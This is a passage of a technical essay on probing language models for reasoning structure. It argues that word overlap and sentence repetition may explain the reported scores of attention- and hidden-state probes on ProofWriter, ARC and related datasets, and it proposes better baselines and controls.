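Invented words prevent recall of facts, but they make it easier to match the question to the premises by shared words. They have no synonyms or familiar associations, so only repetition links one sentence to another. Tokenisers also tend to split them into several tokens, and many attention heads respond more strongly to longer repeated sequences.

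Saparov and He added distractor sentences to stop models from guessing the answer without reasoning, but this doesn't guarantee that distractors and gold premises overlap equally with the query. One of their examples uses real words and has eight premises and the query "Fae is not herbivorous". The proof needs "Fae is a cat", "Each cat is a carnivore" and "Every carnivore is not herbivorous". No distractor mentions Fae or "herbivorous", so one round of matching selects only the first and last of these three premises, which gives an F1 of 0.80. A probe with the same F1 would have an adjusted score of 0.

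In the second round, the score depends on whether the program reduces plurals to singulars. If it does, it also selects the distractor "Carnivores are mammals" and scores 0.86. If it compares exact forms instead, it leaves that sentence out and scores a perfect 1.

| Item | Gold premises | Random choice | All premises | One round | Two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 3 of 8 | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
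| PrOntoQA, "Fae is not herbivorous" | 3 of 8 | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.86 or 1 |
| ProofWriter, "Fiona is nice" | 6 of 23 | 0.26 | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.43 |

Three items are too few to represent whole datasets, but they show that the baseline can range from useless to perfect. Researchers therefore have to compute it on the items they use in their study.

Worked examples in the prompt also complicate this measurement. *Unveiling Reasoning Thresholds in Language Models* (2025) uses PrOntoQA-OOD, an extension of PrOntoQA with a complete set of deduction rules. It puts eight worked examples before the test question for most models and three for GPT-2. If those examples contain words from the query, an attention head that matches words will attend to them too. An audit should count these matches separately from matches in the test question's premises.

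### Explanations linked by shared words

In some datasets, people chose the gold premises, and the instructions they were given affect word overlap. For *WorldTree*, Jansen, Wainwright and colleagues (2018) had annotators write explanations for 1,680 elementary science questions. They required every sentence to share words with the question, the answer or another sentence of the explanation, and the annotation tool displayed these links as coloured lines.

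The requirement for shared words led annotators to include sentences that they might otherwise have left out. Jansen and colleagues label some sentences, such as "To add means to increase", "lexical glue" and call the category artificial because it results from this requirement. *Ranking Facts for Explaining Answers to Elementary Science Questions* (2021) lists word overlap and logical coherence as the two criteria for including a fact. It notes that a series of "lexical hops" can therefore lead from a question to the facts of its explanation.

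Word overlap is thus part of what makes a fact gold in WorldTree, so enough rounds of matching should reach every gold fact. Only precision can fall, and it does when the program has to search the whole collection. According to *On the Challenges of Evaluating Compositional Explanations in Multi-Hop Inference* (2021), the second version of WorldTree has about 9,000 facts, and the average explanation uses six. Words with several meanings lower precision further. Jansen and colleagues mention a system that brings in a sentence about Apple computers when the question is whether apples are fruit.

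EntailmentBank is a less direct case. Dalvi, Jansen and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Answers with Entailment Trees*, had annotators build 1,840 proof trees for science questions. Their guidelines called for fine-grained steps that follow from one another and didn't mention shared words. But most of the facts came from WorldTree, and for each question annotators saw suggestions ranked by models trained on WorldTree's annotations, so the older rule could still influence which facts they chose.

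Dalvi and colleagues also trained a model to build the trees. Given 30 sentences that mixed the gold facts with distractors, it selected facts with an F1 of 89%, but its F1 for the individual steps was only 41%. Selection was easier for short proofs, with an F1 of 97% for one-step trees and 77% for trees with six or more steps. To know how much of the 89% is due to shared words, we would have to run the overlap baseline on the same 30 sentences. If the distractors came from unrelated topics, matching words could work very well.

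### A comparison from mathematics

Earlier research on mathematical text tested systems directly against word matching. The task is to find the earlier definitions and theorems that a proof of a given statement uses. *Natural Language Premise Selection* (2020) found that TF-IDF did worse on premises more steps removed from the statement. BERT did better than TF-IDF. As *A Survey in Mathematical Language Processing* (2022) explains, researchers first scored the task with F1 on pairs of statements and later with ranking measures, so results from different years are hard to compare.

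*TextGraphs 2022 Shared Task on Natural Language Premise Selection* (Valentino, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) reports on a competition that used mean average precision. The average precision for one statement is the mean of the precision values at the ranks of its gold premises. The TF-IDF ranking of the running example starts with P3, D4 and P1, so precision is 1 at P3 and 2/3 at P1. P2 is tied with four distractors for the remaining places, so the average precision is between 0.68 and 0.81, depending on how the program breaks the tie.

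The competition was far harder because systems had to search a collection of 16,205 statements. On a scale from 0 to 100, TF-IDF scored 12.28, and the best of the four systems, which compared vectors from a pretrained transformer, scored 15.39. This lead of about 3 points corresponds to an adjusted score of 0.035. Another system extracted keywords from each statement and used their Jaccard overlap to reorder the TF-IDF results. It scored 14.14, so reordering by keyword overlap achieved about 60% of the best system's gain over TF-IDF.

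The transformers lost their lead on statements with more than 20 gold premises, where TF-IDF scored 7.84, the keyword system 8.02, and the other three between 5.40 and 6.76. Valentino and colleagues suspect that the transformers drifted off topic when a proof needed many steps, although a proof with many premises isn't necessarily deep. These systems are old, and most of them ranked statements by similarity without attempting a proof, so their scores don't indicate what current models can do. But they show that a system can look much more sophisticated than word matching yet find few premises that word matching misses.

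## Rereading a published result: reasoning trees read from attention

In 2023, Hou and colleagues tried to read whole proof trees from the attention weights of GPT-2 and LLaMA. They recovered enough of the trees to conclude that the models often reason in several steps internally. Later work has similarly looked for proof graphs in hidden states. The 2023 study has no overlap baseline, but it describes its design and raw scores in enough detail to estimate how much string matching could have contributed to the result.

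### From attention weights to two scores

Their probe, MechanisticProbe, first predicts which premises belong to the proof tree. Then, given the correct set, it predicts each premise's height in the tree. For a ProofWriter query that needs one rule, the fact has height 0 and the rule has height 1.

A 100-token prompt gives LLaMA millions of attention weights, far too many for a simple classifier. Hou and colleagues reduced them in four steps:

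1. They kept only the attention from the query to the premises.
2. They averaged it over all the heads in a layer.
3. They averaged it over the tokens of each premise and took the maximum over the tokens of the query.
4. They dropped layers whose attention the model could do without, which left 19 of 32 layers when LLaMA worked from examples in the prompt.

Each premise is then represented by 19 numbers, one per layer. In a footnote, Hou and colleagues explain that they averaged over premise tokens because taking the maximum couldn't distinguish premises that share many words. So they knew that shared words affect attention, but they treated this as a pooling problem, not as a rival explanation for their result.

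The classifier is a nearest-neighbour method. It gives a premise the most common label among the labelled premises with the most similar numbers. The released code, *MechanisticProbe* (2023), uses eight neighbours and counts closer ones more heavily. The classifier has no weights to train, which limits how much of the task the probe can learn by itself.

Hou and colleagues measured both stages with macro F1 and adjusted the results for the same probe's score on a randomly initialised LLaMA. For queries that are themselves premises, the probe scored 77.79 on the trained model and 48.10 on the random one. The adjusted score is (77.79 − 48.10) / (100 − 48.10) = 0.572, or 57.2 on their scale of 0 to 100. Below, "selection score" means the adjusted score for finding the useful premises, and "ordering score" means the adjusted score for predicting their heights.

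### The published scores

Hou and colleagues used the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA in two versions. One saw four worked examples before each query, since without examples it only guessed. They fine-tuned the other until it answered every test query correctly. These are the results for ProofWriter queries that need one rule:

| Premises in the prompt | Selection, four examples | Selection, fine-tuned | Ordering, four examples | Ordering, fine-tuned | Accuracy, four examples |
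|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 44.83 | 48.14 | 93.34 | 96.22 | 95.12% |
| 8 | 27.39 | 40.09 | 83.75 | 96.44 | 92.19% |
| 12 | 26.23 | 32.70 | 77.58 | 93.45 | 90.53% |
| 16 | 17.18 | 21.07 | 77.85 | 89.31 | 89.55% |
| 20 | 11.10 | 15.84 | 79.99 | 94.11 | 88.38% |
| 24 | 9.39 | 17.33 | 80.32 | 94.42 | 86.13% |

The selection score falls sharply as the prompt gets longer, while the ordering score stays near 80 or above. Hou and colleagues concluded that attention contains some information about which premises are useful and much more about their order.

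They also tested the prompted model on ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions. The selection score was 97.49 for one-step explanations and 96.49 for two-step ones, although LLaMA answered only about 56% of the questions correctly. The ordering scores were lower, at 61.73 and 53.40.

To see where in the network this information appears, the researchers gave the probe attention from the first layer only, then from the first two, and so on. On both datasets, the selection score levelled off at layer 2, while the ordering score kept rising until the middle layers. They took this to mean that LLaMA finds the useful premises almost immediately and then reasons with them.

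Finally, they drew 2,048 random samples of 64 to 128 ProofWriter queries and compared the scores with the prompted model's accuracy on each sample. Accuracy correlated at 0.27 with the selection score and at 0.71 with the ordering score. The two scores were practically uncorrelated with each other.

A low selection score doesn't mean that a model fails to find the premises. The fine-tuned model made no mistakes, yet it scored only 17.33 with 24 premises. Averaging over all the heads in a layer can easily hide a few heads that find the premises, and Hou and colleagues acknowledge that heads may have different functions. A separate question is whether the scores above zero are evidence of premise selection at all.

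### How much string matching could explain

Hou and colleagues did not test for string matching, so what follows is a reading of their design and not one of their findings.

The released code drops proofs that rely on the absence of a fact, so a query that needs no rule either restates a fact or negates it. A program that picks the premise sharing the most words with the query would nearly always be right, failing mainly on pairs like "The cat chases the dog" and "The dog chases the cat". The probe's raw score of 77.79 is well below that.

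Queries that need one rule aren't much harder for a matcher, because every gold premise normally shares a word with the query. In the running example, the gold premises for "Erin is rough" are P1 and P2. One exception is a rule that concludes something about Erin from a fact about Dave.

Hou and colleagues left out longer proofs, which would have been more informative. Their appendix, the source of the running example's three gold premises, explains why. A model could apply the rules to "Erin is cold" one at a time, or it could first combine them into "If someone is cold then they are white". These give different trees, and nobody knows which one to look for. This is a good reason not to score the order of steps in such proofs. But the restriction to at most one rule, which kept about 70% of the data, also removed the informative rules, those that share no content word with the query. The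 selection score doesn't depend on the order of the steps, so they could still have reported it for longer proofs.

A toy calculation shows what a matching head would contribute to the probe. With "Erin is rough" as the query, only P1 and P2 of the running example's eight premises are gold. The hypothetical head gives a weight of 0.3 to each repeat of "Erin" or "rough" and almost nothing to other words. P1 and "Erin is young" (D4) each have four tokens, counting the full stop, so each averages 0.3 / 4 = 0.075. P2 and "If someone is rough then they are white" (P3) each have nine, so each averages 0.033. The other four premises get almost nothing.

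Selecting every premise that gets some attention would give P1, P2, P3 and D4. F1 is 0.67 for the gold premises and 0.80 for the distractors, so macro F1 is 0.733. LLaMA's raw score for prompts with eight premises was 0.734. The close match is a coincidence, since this is a single invented example, but the example shows that a score of this size doesn't require any deduction.

With 24 premises, the probe's raw score was 0.533. A probe that labeled every premise a distractor would get 0.48, so this one must have missed most of the gold premises. Selecting every premise that shares a word with the query would probably do better. In the ProofWriter prompt with the query "Fiona is nice", five of 23 premises share a word with the query. If five of 24 did, including both gold ones, selecting those five would give a macro F1 of 0.75. With ten such premises, it would still be 0.56. A matching head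 would also produce roughly the same fall in the selection score, because longer prompts contain more distractors that repeat the query's words.

The released code makes the probe's input even more like a matching score. For each premise token, it takes the highest attention from any query token, then averages these values over the premise.

### What a random model controls for

Adjusting for a randomly initialised model does not solve this problem, because heads learn to match words in training. A random scoring matrix has no tendency to favour repeated words, so a random model does not match strings.

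The baseline measures how well the probe can score from other sources, such as sentence length, position, and the arbitrary bias of random weights toward certain words. Subtracting it leaves the whole contribution of string matching in the selection score. Only an overlap baseline could remove that contribution.

In *MechanisticProbe*, the random model used as a baseline is also treated differently from the prompted model. It sees no worked examples, its probe reads all 32 layers, and the code averages over query tokens, whereas it takes the maximum for the prompted model. Part of the adjusted score could therefore come from these differences. This matters less than the missing overlap baseline, but anyone repeating the study should treat the two models alike.

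The plateau at layer 2 fits string matching well. A same-token head can work in the first layer, and an induction head needs only two layers. Choosing P1 over D4 takes more steps, because the model has to connect "rough" in the query with P2 and then "cold" in P2 with P1. It can make some of these connections while it processes the premises, so an early plateau doesn't rule them out. But the simpler explanation is that the first two layers find repeated words and later layers add little that this probe can detect.

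Comparing only premises with equal overlap, such as P1 with D4, would be a better test, and it would need no new attention data.

### Where ARC's unused statements come from

The ARC result looks much stronger, with selection scores above 96, but those scores depend on what the useful statements were mixed with. In *STREET*, Ribeiro, Wang and colleagues (2023) built the version of ARC that Hou and colleagues used. They took the explanations from EntailmentBank. Because they weren't interested in retrieval, they added only the gold premises to each question, so the prompts contain no irrelevant science facts.

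The probe still needs some unused statements to distinguish from the used ones. STREET divides each item into numbered pieces of text. One of its examples has three premises about sunrise and sunset, a question about which event happens daily, four answer options, an intermediate conclusion, and a final line that names the correct option. The released MechanisticProbe code removes the final line and treats all the other pieces as statements. It counts the three premises and the intermediate conclusion as useful, and the question and the four options as useless.

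The code then adds the question and options again at the end, as the query. Every useless statement in this example is a word-for-word copy of part of the query, so a program could classify all nine statements correctly by checking whether each one occurs there. Overlap marks the useless statements here rather than the useful ones, but a nearest-neighbour classifier can use either pattern because it learns from labelled examples.

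Long exact repeats are also what many attention heads respond to most strongly. A selection score of 97.49 is therefore unsurprising, and it is almost no evidence of finding the facts that an explanation needs. It also makes sense that the score could be so high while LLaMA got nearly half the questions wrong.

The ordering score on ARC also has a problem, because the prompt already contains the intermediate conclusion and LLaMA doesn't have to derive it. In the sunrise example, the premises come first and the conclusion comes after the options, immediately before the repeated question, so the probe might separate premises from conclusion by position. However, the ordering scores were modest, so if position was a cue, the probe didn't use it very well.

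### Telling facts from rules

The ordering score on ProofWriter is better evidence for Hou and colleagues' conclusion. It stays high in long prompts, and word matching doesn't obviously explain it, since both gold premises contain one of the query's words.

When a proof has at most one rule, ordering the premises normally means telling a fact from a rule. "Erin is cold" and "If someone is cold then they are rough" differ in length and in words such as "if" and "someone". The released code also reads attention from prompts that list all the facts before all the rules. A classifier could use any of these differences to order the two premises without any information about how they combine in the proof.

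The toy head from the earlier calculation happens to do this. It gives both facts about Erin an average of 0.075 and both rules with "rough" an average of 0.033, because a rule spreads the same weight over more tokens. Its ordering would be perfect, but its selection would include two distractors. Hou and colleagues found the same combination of high ordering scores and much lower selection scores. Real ProofWriter rules vary more in length, and some are almost as short as facts ("Cold people are rough"), so sentence length alone probably wouldn't give perfect ordering scores on the dataset.

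An untrained model provides some evidence that the probe can order premises correctly without any reasoning by the model. In prompts with two premises, one fact and one rule, the probe ordered them perfectly even when it read attention from a randomly initialised LLaMA. With four or more premises, however, the random model's raw ordering score fell to between 44 and 55, while the trained model's stayed at 87 or above. Training therefore makes the difference between facts and rules much easier to read from attention, possibly because LLaMA learns to process conditional sentences differently. That is useful for reasoning but isn't the same as combining a particular fact and rule.

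Two observations count against the simplest version of this explanation. Sentence length is as easy to read from layer 2 as from layer 10, yet the ordering score keeps rising until the middle layers. The ordering score also has a correlation of 0.71 with accuracy, which would be surprising if the score measured only a superficial feature.

Prompt length could explain some of the correlation between the ordering score and accuracy. The released code draws its samples from prompts of all lengths, and both measures tend to be higher for short prompts, so a sample with many short prompts would score well on both. But the selection score depends even more on prompt length, and its correlation with accuracy is only 0.27, so length probably doesn't explain all of the ordering score's correlation. Perhaps LLaMA answers better when it clearly distinguishes facts from rules. That would be an interesting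 result about how it represents the prompt, but it wouldn't show that a proof tree had been recovered.

A study could separate these possibilities by testing whether the probe can order two rules in the same proof, since the rules look alike and differ only in their role. This again requires longer proofs. The problem of alternative trees would remain, but a researcher could score the probe against each tree and report all the scores.

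### The robustness test

Hou and colleagues also tested how LLaMA's accuracy changed when they negated a randomly chosen useless premise, so that "Erin is young" became "That Erin is young is false". The correct answer stayed the same. They report that accuracy fell by about 10% in samples with ordering scores below 0.7 and rose by about 4% in samples with high scores. They concluded that LLaMA's predictions are more reliable when its attention encodes the gold tree.

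Even if this result holds, it doesn't distinguish deduction from word matching. The negated sentence keeps all its content words, so an attention head that matches on "Erin" would attend to it much as before. The test measures how well a model tolerates an odd sentence, which it could do for many reasons.

To avoid changing a useful premise, the *MechanisticProbe* code checks whether the sentence occurs in the annotated proof. But the annotation contains labels for facts and rules, not their text, so the check never finds a match, and the code always negates the first sentence of the prompt, even when the proof needs it. Negating a needed fact can change the correct answer, but the code keeps the old one, so it can count sound reasoning as an error. If the published figures come from this version of the code, it isn't possible to tell how much of the drop in accuracy reflects a lack of robustness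 and how much comes from negating needed facts.

### Sorting numbers

In the most convincing part of the study, which uses a different task, Hou and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 to read a list of 16 numbers and output the k-th smallest, with a separate model for each k from 1 to 8. The prompt contains only the list, so no query words could point to the answer. In the proof tree, the leaves are the k smallest numbers and the root is the k-th smallest.

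GPT-2 got no answers right without fine-tuning. The fine-tuned models got between 91% and 99.6% right, with selection scores from 77 to 94 and ordering scores from 88 to 98. The early layers attended to the k smallest numbers, and the later layers attended to the answer. The ordering score became high only at layer 10 of 12.

When Hou and colleagues made the lists longer, the first stage also held up better than the second. With 64 numbers, accuracy fell from almost 100% to around 15% as k rose from 1 to 32. The selection score stayed above 30, while the ordering score dropped to zero at around k = 20. This fits a model that first narrows down the candidates and then fails to choose among them.

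They also tested whether the models use this attention. For each head, they measured whether its attention concentrated on numbers of a particular size or on particular positions in the list. Removing the 10% of heads most focused on size greatly reduced accuracy, but removing the 40% most focused on position had little effect. For k = 1, GPT-2 still did well without the 90% of heads most focused on position.

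This is good evidence that GPT-2 finds the relevant numbers by their size and needs the heads that do so. The result doesn't carry over very well to ProofWriter. Size is a property of each number, and k never changes within a model, so a head can learn a fixed preference for small numbers. Whether "Erin is cold" is a gold premise depends on the query and on the rules in the prompt, so a fixed preference for certain sentences couldn't pick it out.

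Hou and colleagues did not repeat the head-removal test on ProofWriter. The nearest equivalent, removing attention from whole layers, lowered LLaMA's accuracy by only about 2%, but this shows which layers matter, not what the remaining heads respond to. Removing heads one at a time would be a start, though a head that only matches repeated words could also be necessary for correct answers. Activation patching, which copies internal states from one run of a model into another, is more targeted. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts* (2025) uses it to trace how information moves through a model during multi-step arithmetic. For ProofWriter, a researcher could patch between two prompts with the same words but different proofs, such as one with P2 and one with P2 reversed. If a head's output affects the answer differently in the two cases, the repeated words can't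 be the cause of the difference.

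## Checking probes on hidden states for word cues

Hidden states are a natural place to look for proof structure because they contain what the network has computed about a sentence, while attention weights show where a head reads. Hidden states also carry simpler information, such as which words a sentence contains and whether the same sentence appeared earlier in the prompt, and a probe can use that instead of proof structure.

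### Subtracting one sentence from another

A probe that predicts whether one statement leads directly to another must compare the two. One method is to average the hidden states over each statement's tokens, take the absolute difference between the two averages in each dimension, and train a linear map from the result to a single score.

Words in both statements tend to cancel in the subtraction. Suppose each hidden state is just one of the idealised word vectors used earlier, which are perpendicular and have a squared length of 3. For "Erin is cold" and "Erin is rough", the difference is (cold − rough)/3, with a squared length of 6/9 ≈ 0.67. For "Erin is cold" and "Dave is kind", the squared length doubles to 1.33 because the names differ too. A linear map with negative weights gives the first pair the higher score, so the probe can predict links from shared words alone.

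Real hidden states also contain context, but averaging them doesn't remove the effect of shared words. In the paraphrase comparisons by Rizwan and colleagues, averaged hidden states generally worked better than the last token's hidden state, but there were still many errors in which shared words outweighed meaning. Even models trained specifically to compare meanings struggled when the sentences differed only in an attribute or a relation, as many ProofWriter sentences do.

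The errors were most common in the middle layers, where a linear probe also had the most trouble recovering which word a hidden state came from. Showing that a probe can't identify individual words well from a layer's hidden states therefore doesn't rule out an effect of shared words.

### Reasoning DAG Probing

Zhong and colleagues, whose ProofWriter prompt about Fiona appeared earlier, call their method Reasoning DAG Probing. A DAG, or directed acyclic graph, is like a proof tree except that one conclusion can be used in several later steps. The nodes are the facts that a proof uses, the conclusions it derives, and the query. Each rule appears as edges from the statements it needs to the statement it yields.

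For each node, they gave the model all the premises in the prompt, followed by the text of that one node. They averaged the hidden states over the node's tokens and trained three linear probes at every layer:

- **Depth.** If d(v) is the length of the longest path from statement v to the query, the depth of v is the largest d in the graph minus d(v). The query is therefore the deepest node. The probe learns to give a statement a higher score than one a level above it.
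- **Distance.** For two statements on the same path, the probe predicts the number of steps between them from the absolute difference of their vectors.
- **Adjacency.** From the same difference, the probe predicts whether an edge connects the two statements.

In Qwen3-14B, which has 40 layers, all three scores rose quickly in the early layers, peaked around layer 25 and then declined slightly. Several other models showed a similar pattern. Zhong and colleagues also combined the three predictions to reconstruct whole graphs, and the reconstructions were also most accurate in the middle layers.

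Zhong and colleagues compared the probes with three baselines. The node-only baseline, which gives the model the node's text without the premises, retained a weak signal. The bag-of-words baseline, which replaces the hidden states with word features, did worse still. The shuffled-label baseline permutes the correct depths, distances and edges before training, and its correlations were close to zero. The main probes did much better than all three, and Zhong and colleagues concluded that the graph structure comes from the model's processing of the full set of premises and not from shallow features of the text.

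This experiment doesn't test premise selection. Every node comes from the gold proof, so the probes never have to distinguish a gold premise from a distractor. The input doesn't include the query, except when the query is the node being probed. At most, the probes could show that the model represents how many steps separate a statement from the facts in the prompt. That would be an interesting finding about deduction only if no simpler cue gives the same scores.

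### Sentences that the prompt already contains

Facts in the graph repeat sentences of the prompt word for word, while derived conclusions normally don't. A probe could therefore separate the shallowest nodes from the deeper ones by detecting repetition. The argument and calculations here analyze the design, and Zhong and colleagues did not test it in this way.

The network can easily register repetition. When it reads "Fiona is cold" for the second time, attention heads that match repeated text find the same three words in a row earlier in the context. For "Fiona is green", they find only "Fiona is". Other research suggests that probes can detect this difference. *Detecting Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) trained a probe on activations to recognise text that repeats something earlier in the context. The probe worked even for inexact repeats, such as a web address made from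 the title of a blog post.

The proof of "Fiona is nice" shows how far this cue could go. Its graph contains one fact and five conclusions:

| Statement | Depth | Occurs in the prompt | Rules away from the facts, by shared words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiona is cold | 0 | Yes | 0 |
| Fiona is green | 1 | No | 1 |
| Fiona is young | 2 | No | 2 |
| Fiona is smart | 3 | No | 1 |
| Fiona is red | 4 | No | 2 |
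| Fiona is nice | 5 | No | 2 |

A program that checks only whether a statement occurs in the prompt ranks "Fiona is cold" first and ties the other five. This ranking has a Spearman correlation of 0.65 with the correct depths.

The last column comes from a slightly better program. It starts from the two facts about Fiona, that she is cold and kind, and counts the rules between them and the statement's attribute. Like the earlier rounds of matching, it ignores which half of a rule is the condition. Given the rule that kind and smart people are cold, it therefore wrongly puts "smart" one rule away. The count still has a correlation of 0.77 with depth.

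This graph seems typical. In a graph with one statement at each of six levels, five pairs of statements are one level apart, four are two levels apart, and so on down to one pair five levels apart. The test set has 6,026, 4,816, 3,575, 2,342 and 1,145 pairs at distances of one to five levels, in nearly the same proportions. Most of the graphs must therefore have close to one statement per level, with one fact at the start.

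In such graphs, the three probes measure almost the same thing, so high scores on all three are closer to one piece of evidence than to three. The distance between two statements is usually just the difference between their depths, and repetition alone gives a correlation of 0.34 with distance in the Fiona graph. Adjacency also follows largely from depth, since 90% of pairs one level apart are adjacent, compared with 8% to 11% of pairs further apart. A program given every statement's depth could connect all pairs one level apart and get an F1 of 0.86 on the test set.

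Shared words within pairs matter less here than one might expect from the toy calculation. All six statements in the Fiona graph begin with "Fiona is", so every pair shares those words. Shared words may matter more in GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, where consecutive steps often mention the same person or quantity. Zhong and colleagues found that the node-only and bag-of-words baselines did slightly better on GSM8K than on ProofWriter, and suggest this is probably because surface cues are more informative in GSM8K.

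Repetition probably isn't the whole explanation for the ProofWriter results. Matching heads can detect a repeated sentence in the first few layers, yet the scores kept rising until around layer 25. Zhong and colleagues also found that the best layer for predicting a statement's depth was later for deeper statements. A yes-or-no signal for repetition wouldn't produce that pattern, because it treats all derived conclusions alike. The model quite possibly works out some of the conclusions, but it's unclear how much of the overall score depends on this.

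### Why the baselines miss repetition

The node-only baseline can't detect repetition because it has no prompt to compare the node with. Without the prompt, it can't determine which of "Fiona is cold" and "Fiona is green" is among the premises.

The bag-of-words baseline has the same problem, and adding the premises' words wouldn't fix it. The premises are the same for every node in a graph, so their word counts would cancel whenever a linear probe compared two nodes. The probe would need a feature that combines the node's sentence with the premises, such as whether the sentence occurs in the prompt.

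Shuffling the labels breaks the connection between depth and everything else, including repetition, so even a probe that relied entirely on repetition would fail under this control. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026), which studies a different application, uses shuffled labels to test whether a probe depends on the real association between labels and hidden states, and a separate TF-IDF classifier to measure how well the words alone predict the labels. In three of the models it examined, the probes beat the TF-IDF classifier at most layers, but it cautions that this doesn't rule out every lexical or contextual correlation.

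### Control tasks and random labels

Control tasks, the test for memorisation mentioned earlier, are a more demanding use of random labels. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) asked whether a probe reads linguistic structure from a model or learns the task by itself. They studied probes that predict each word's part of speech from ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, the same one wherever the word occurred.

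Selectivity is a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A linear probe scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, so its selectivity was 26.0 points. A small neural network scored almost the same on real tags, 97.3%, but 92.8% on random ones, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points and its high accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo. When the task was to find each word's parent in the parse tree, a similar network did slightly better on the control task (93.0%) than on the real one (92.3%).

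Selectivity can also change how layers compare. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but it was more selective on the second. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the higher accuracy on the first layer came from easier access to word identity.

Later studies questioned what the control score measures. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that a lookup table with nothing to train solves the control task for every word already seen. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy dropped substantially when the probes were run on a randomly initialised model, so the score depends on the hidden states as well as the probe.

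Even a perfect control task of this kind would not control for overlap, because it labels individual words and overlap is a relation between two pieces of text. For example, "Fiona is cold" can repeat a premise in one prompt and be a derived conclusion in another. The random labels are unrelated to overlap, so a probe that detects only repetition would do badly on the control task but could still reach a correlation of around 0.65 on the real task. It would then look highly selective, and a researcher might take that as evidence that it had found the proof graph.

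The labels in Zhong and colleagues' shuffled baseline are unrelated even to the words, so almost any probe would fail to find a pattern that carries over to new graphs. To test for repetition, a researcher could instead train the same kind of probe to predict whether a sentence occurs in the prompt. If this probe did well at the same layers as the depth probe, repetition would be a serious candidate explanation for the depth probe's success.

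### Taking repetition out of the score

Two tests would help, and the first needs no new runs of the model. A researcher would train a probe only on whether the node's sentence occurs in the prompt, and report its scores next to the others. This baseline should also include the number of rules linked by shared words.

The researcher would then score the depth probe on derived conclusions only. In the Fiona graph, this leaves five statements, none of which occurs in the prompt, so the repetition feature can't order them. If the probe still ordered them well, repetition would not explain that result. The rule-counting program's correlation with depth also falls on these five statements, from 0.77 to 0.58.

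In the second test, the researcher rewrites the node text, for example as "Coldness is one of Fiona's traits". This sentence no longer repeats a premise exactly, although they still share the word "Fiona". The researcher should reword the conclusions in the same way, because otherwise the unusual wording would distinguish the facts from the conclusions. Even then, the model could match the fact to a premise by meaning, so success on this test would rule out only exact repetition as the explanation.

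ProofWriter also offers some natural test cases. In the Fiona prompt, one rule begins "If Gary is kind and Gary is green", which contains the words "Gary is green" without asserting them. Testing a probe on conclusions that appear inside a rule like this would show whether the probe responds to the repeated words or to the prompt asserting them.

Zhong and colleagues adapted their probes from the structural probe, which predicts the distance between words in a parse tree, so an earlier test of structural probes is a useful precedent. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, trained such probes on ordinary English and then replaced many words in the test sentences with invented ones, which left the parse trees unchanged. They also computed baselines that ignored the words, including one that always predicted the most common tree structure for a sentence of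 that length.

BERT's lead over that baseline in correlation with the true distances shrank by 53%, from 0.078 to 0.037. RoBERTa's lead shrank by 77%, and GPT-2 fell below even a baseline that only connected neighbouring words. On a second type of probe, BERT still led the best baseline by 20.4 points. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell did not conclude that the models lack syntax, because the probes had not been trained on invented words. Similarly, if a probe fails on reworded nodes, the researcher should train a new one on reworded text before concluding anything about the model.

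### Does steering answer the objection?

Zhong and colleagues also changed the hidden states to see whether the answers improved. They let Qwen3-4B write the first 384 tokens of its reasoning on a ProofWriter question, then located the places that mentioned nodes of the gold proof. They shifted the hidden states there by at most 0.1% of their size, so that the probes' predictions moved closer to the correct graph, and let the model continue writing.

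The test used 121 questions that the model had originally answered incorrectly, with three continuations each. Without steering, 47 of the 363 continuations reached the right answer. One intervention raised this to 63, a second, later in the text, to 71, and a third to 73. Every steered run did better than any of the three unsteered runs. On questions that the model had originally answered correctly, steering hardly changed the total, which was 332 without it and between 331 and 336 with it.

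This is evidence that the intervention affects behaviour, but it doesn't show what the probes detect. If they partly detect whether the prompt states a sentence, the intervention could strengthen the model's distinction between stated and unstated sentences. This might well improve its answers, since confusing given facts with unproved ones easily leads to errors.

The comparison also lacks a control with random changes. The procedure uses the gold proof to choose which tokens to alter, so changing those tokens in any direction might help. A better comparison would include one condition that changes the same tokens by the same amount in random directions, and another that pushes them towards an incorrect graph.

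In a different setting, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, tried to correct a model's wrong answers by steering it from one type of reasoning towards another. This fixed 40.0% of the answers, while steering with random directions of the same size fixed 31.7% on average, and the difference was not significant (p = 0.286). They tested at most 15 wrong answers, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. Still, because random directions also fixed some answers, comparing steering with no steering can't show that the chosen direction matters.

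Zhong and colleagues also found that their graph scores rose as the model wrote a correct solution but stayed fairly flat when the answer would be wrong. Repetition might also explain this. In one version of the test, they added each node's text after the partial solution. If the model had already written "Fiona is green" and then "Fiona is young", those nodes repeated its own text, and their depth could largely be inferred from the order of the statements. Correct solutions probably contain more of these statements. In the other version, the probes read the hidden states where the model itself mentioned the nodes, so position in the text could be a cue. A baseline for these tests should therefore search the generated text as well as the prompt.

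### Two studies of reasoning, with opposite results

Two studies from 2026 tested whether simpler explanations could account for the success of probes that detect kinds of reasoning. The probes' success disappeared in one study, but most of it remained in the other.

Sahoo and colleagues gave Qwen3-14B 250 questions from each of three benchmarks, one each for deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning. Abduction means choosing the best explanation for some observations. At layer 32, a linear probe identified the type of reasoning with 100% accuracy. But each type came from its own benchmark, so the probe might have been detecting the benchmark instead. When the researchers used a regression to remove whatever the hidden states shared with the benchmark's identity, the number of answer options and the length of the response, accuracy fell to about 33.5%, compared with 33.3% for guessing.

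Sahoo and colleagues concluded that the separation came entirely from task format, but their test doesn't support so strong a claim. Each type of reasoning had its own benchmark, so the regression would also have removed any real difference between the average hidden states for the three types. A linear probe would then have had little left to detect, whatever the model represented. The researchers acknowledge that the correction may have removed genuine signal, and suggest correcting only for the number of options and the response length in future. Still, they did show that 100% accuracy in such a design is not evidence of distinct kinds of reasoning.

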